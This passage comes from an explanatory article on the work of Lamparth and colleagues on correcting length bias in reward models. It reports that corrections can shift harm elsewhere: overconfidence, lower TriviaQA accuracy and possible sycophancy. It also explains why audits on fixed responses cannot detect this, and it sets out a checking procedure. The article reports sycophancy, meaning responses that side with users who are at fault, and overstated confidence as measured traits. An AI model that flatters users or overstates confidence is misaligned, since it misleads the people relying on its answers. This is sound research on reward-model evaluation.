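The third measurement is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, its confidence would be no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

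In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than ordinary training on this reward, caused the changes in the other runs. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 0.04, so the cause of the harm is less certain than the harm itself. Shorter answers may leave less room to recall a fact. A designer could test this by limiting the model trained without a penalty to the same number of tokens. If its accuracy also fell, brevity would explain much of the loss.

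The researchers also chose the penalty sizes in advance, rather than basing them on a measured bias in this reward model. Recent Skywork reward models already undervalue verbose solutions to mathematics problems, so the penalty may have corrected for a bias that was small or absent. A weaker penalty, based on comparisons like those in the kettle example, might do less harm.

Another result shows why a correlation between traits isn't enough to predict substitution. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that penalising length could increase sycophancy, but the GRPO runs showed no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

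### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested the length calibration by Huang, Qiu and colleagues on five reward models. Across all the responses to a set of open-ended prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure, the calibration almost eliminated the length bias.

Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the calibration. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the calibration, and the four newer models' scores correlated more strongly with length than before.

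The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of many answers. On the open-ended prompts, the calibration lowered the length-adjusted win rate with two reward models and raised it with two others. On the mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with one reward model. The researchers didn't measure other unwanted traits in this test, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

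### Why tests on fixed responses can't settle the question

Developers usually test a reward on an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses such as a benchmark. But training depends on the policy-induced distribution, the responses the model produces after being trained on the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every audited response.

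The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward, beta and the audited responses the same, so every test on the audited responses gives the same result. But the outcome of training differs, because length, confidence and quality are correlated differently in each starting model's answers. With a length bonus of 0.2 and a beta of 0.1, the formula for normally distributed traits gives four different outcomes.

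| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +1 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +1 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. An audit can still reveal that a correction failed to reduce the bias it targeted. The proof also depends on the audited responses not coming from the starting model. If they did, these correlations would be visible, and a designer with enough samples could estimate the outcome from the formula for the best policy. In practice, though, training with a small beta often favours answers too rare to appear in the sample.

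Accuracy on ranked pairs also stays the same when the scale of the scores changes, even though that affects training in the same way as a change in beta.

Testing the trained policies' own answers can distinguish the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this too, but the proof is short because the outcomes are defined by what happens to quality and traits in those answers. The assumptions are harder to meet, since the designer must be able to measure true quality and have a complete list of the unwanted traits. It must also be possible to vary each trait separately, which isn't always the case (a three-word answer can't contain ten bulleted lists). And the theorem describes policies that have reached the optimum for their rewards, while a real test measures only the policies that training produced.

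### What a review of 30 methods found

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of those comes from the reviewers' own retests. Another 12 tested a policy and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other unwanted traits to rule out a contaminated success or substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's true quality changed. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy sounded.

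The reviewers conclude that no method came with the evidence needed to certify that it had worked. Many of the methods appeared before anyone had proposed this standard, and some may well have worked without moving a bias elsewhere. One of the five methods with a loss is the linear correction by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the review. In the retest, it still improved results with four of five reward models.

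### Checking a correction before relying on it

The designer should compare the corrected reward with the original by using both to select answers or to train models. Selecting answers takes less compute. The designer samples perhaps 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, finds the highest-scoring answer to each prompt under each reward, and compares the two sets. Because both rewards score the same answers, luck in the sampling affects them equally. If the comparison suggests that the correction worked, the designer should follow it with a short reinforcement learning run on each reward, which is a harder test.

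Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families, because a correction can work on one and fail on another. Comparing two rewards on two starting models with four seeds each takes 16 runs. If that is too many, the designer can use selection on both models and train only the one intended for release.

The designer should report length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness for every policy, even the traits nobody meant to change. The model should write its own answers in the test of correctness, because multiple-choice questions did not reveal the loss seen on TriviaQA. To detect a drop from 56% to 53% four times out of five, the test would need about 4,300 questions per model if the two sets of results were independent.

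Tracking more traits produces more false alarms. With ten independent traits and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. The designer can rerun the test on new prompts to see whether the change persists. Averages can also hide a problem. If a model becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may not change, so the designer should report confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

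The designer should also report the spread of the reward's scores before and after the correction. If the spread has changed, the designer can rescale the corrected scores to the original spread and repeat the comparison to see whether the change in scale caused the difference.

Even a careful test can only show what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel", where the panel is the set of traits someone chose to track. A panel of length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed ChatGPT's goblins. Comparing the two trained policies' token probabilities, as *Diff Mining* does for models before and after fine-tuning, could reveal words that nobody thought to count. People can also read unlabelled pairs of answers from the two policies and describe any differences. If several readers mention the same difference, the designer can add it to the panel and measure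 it.
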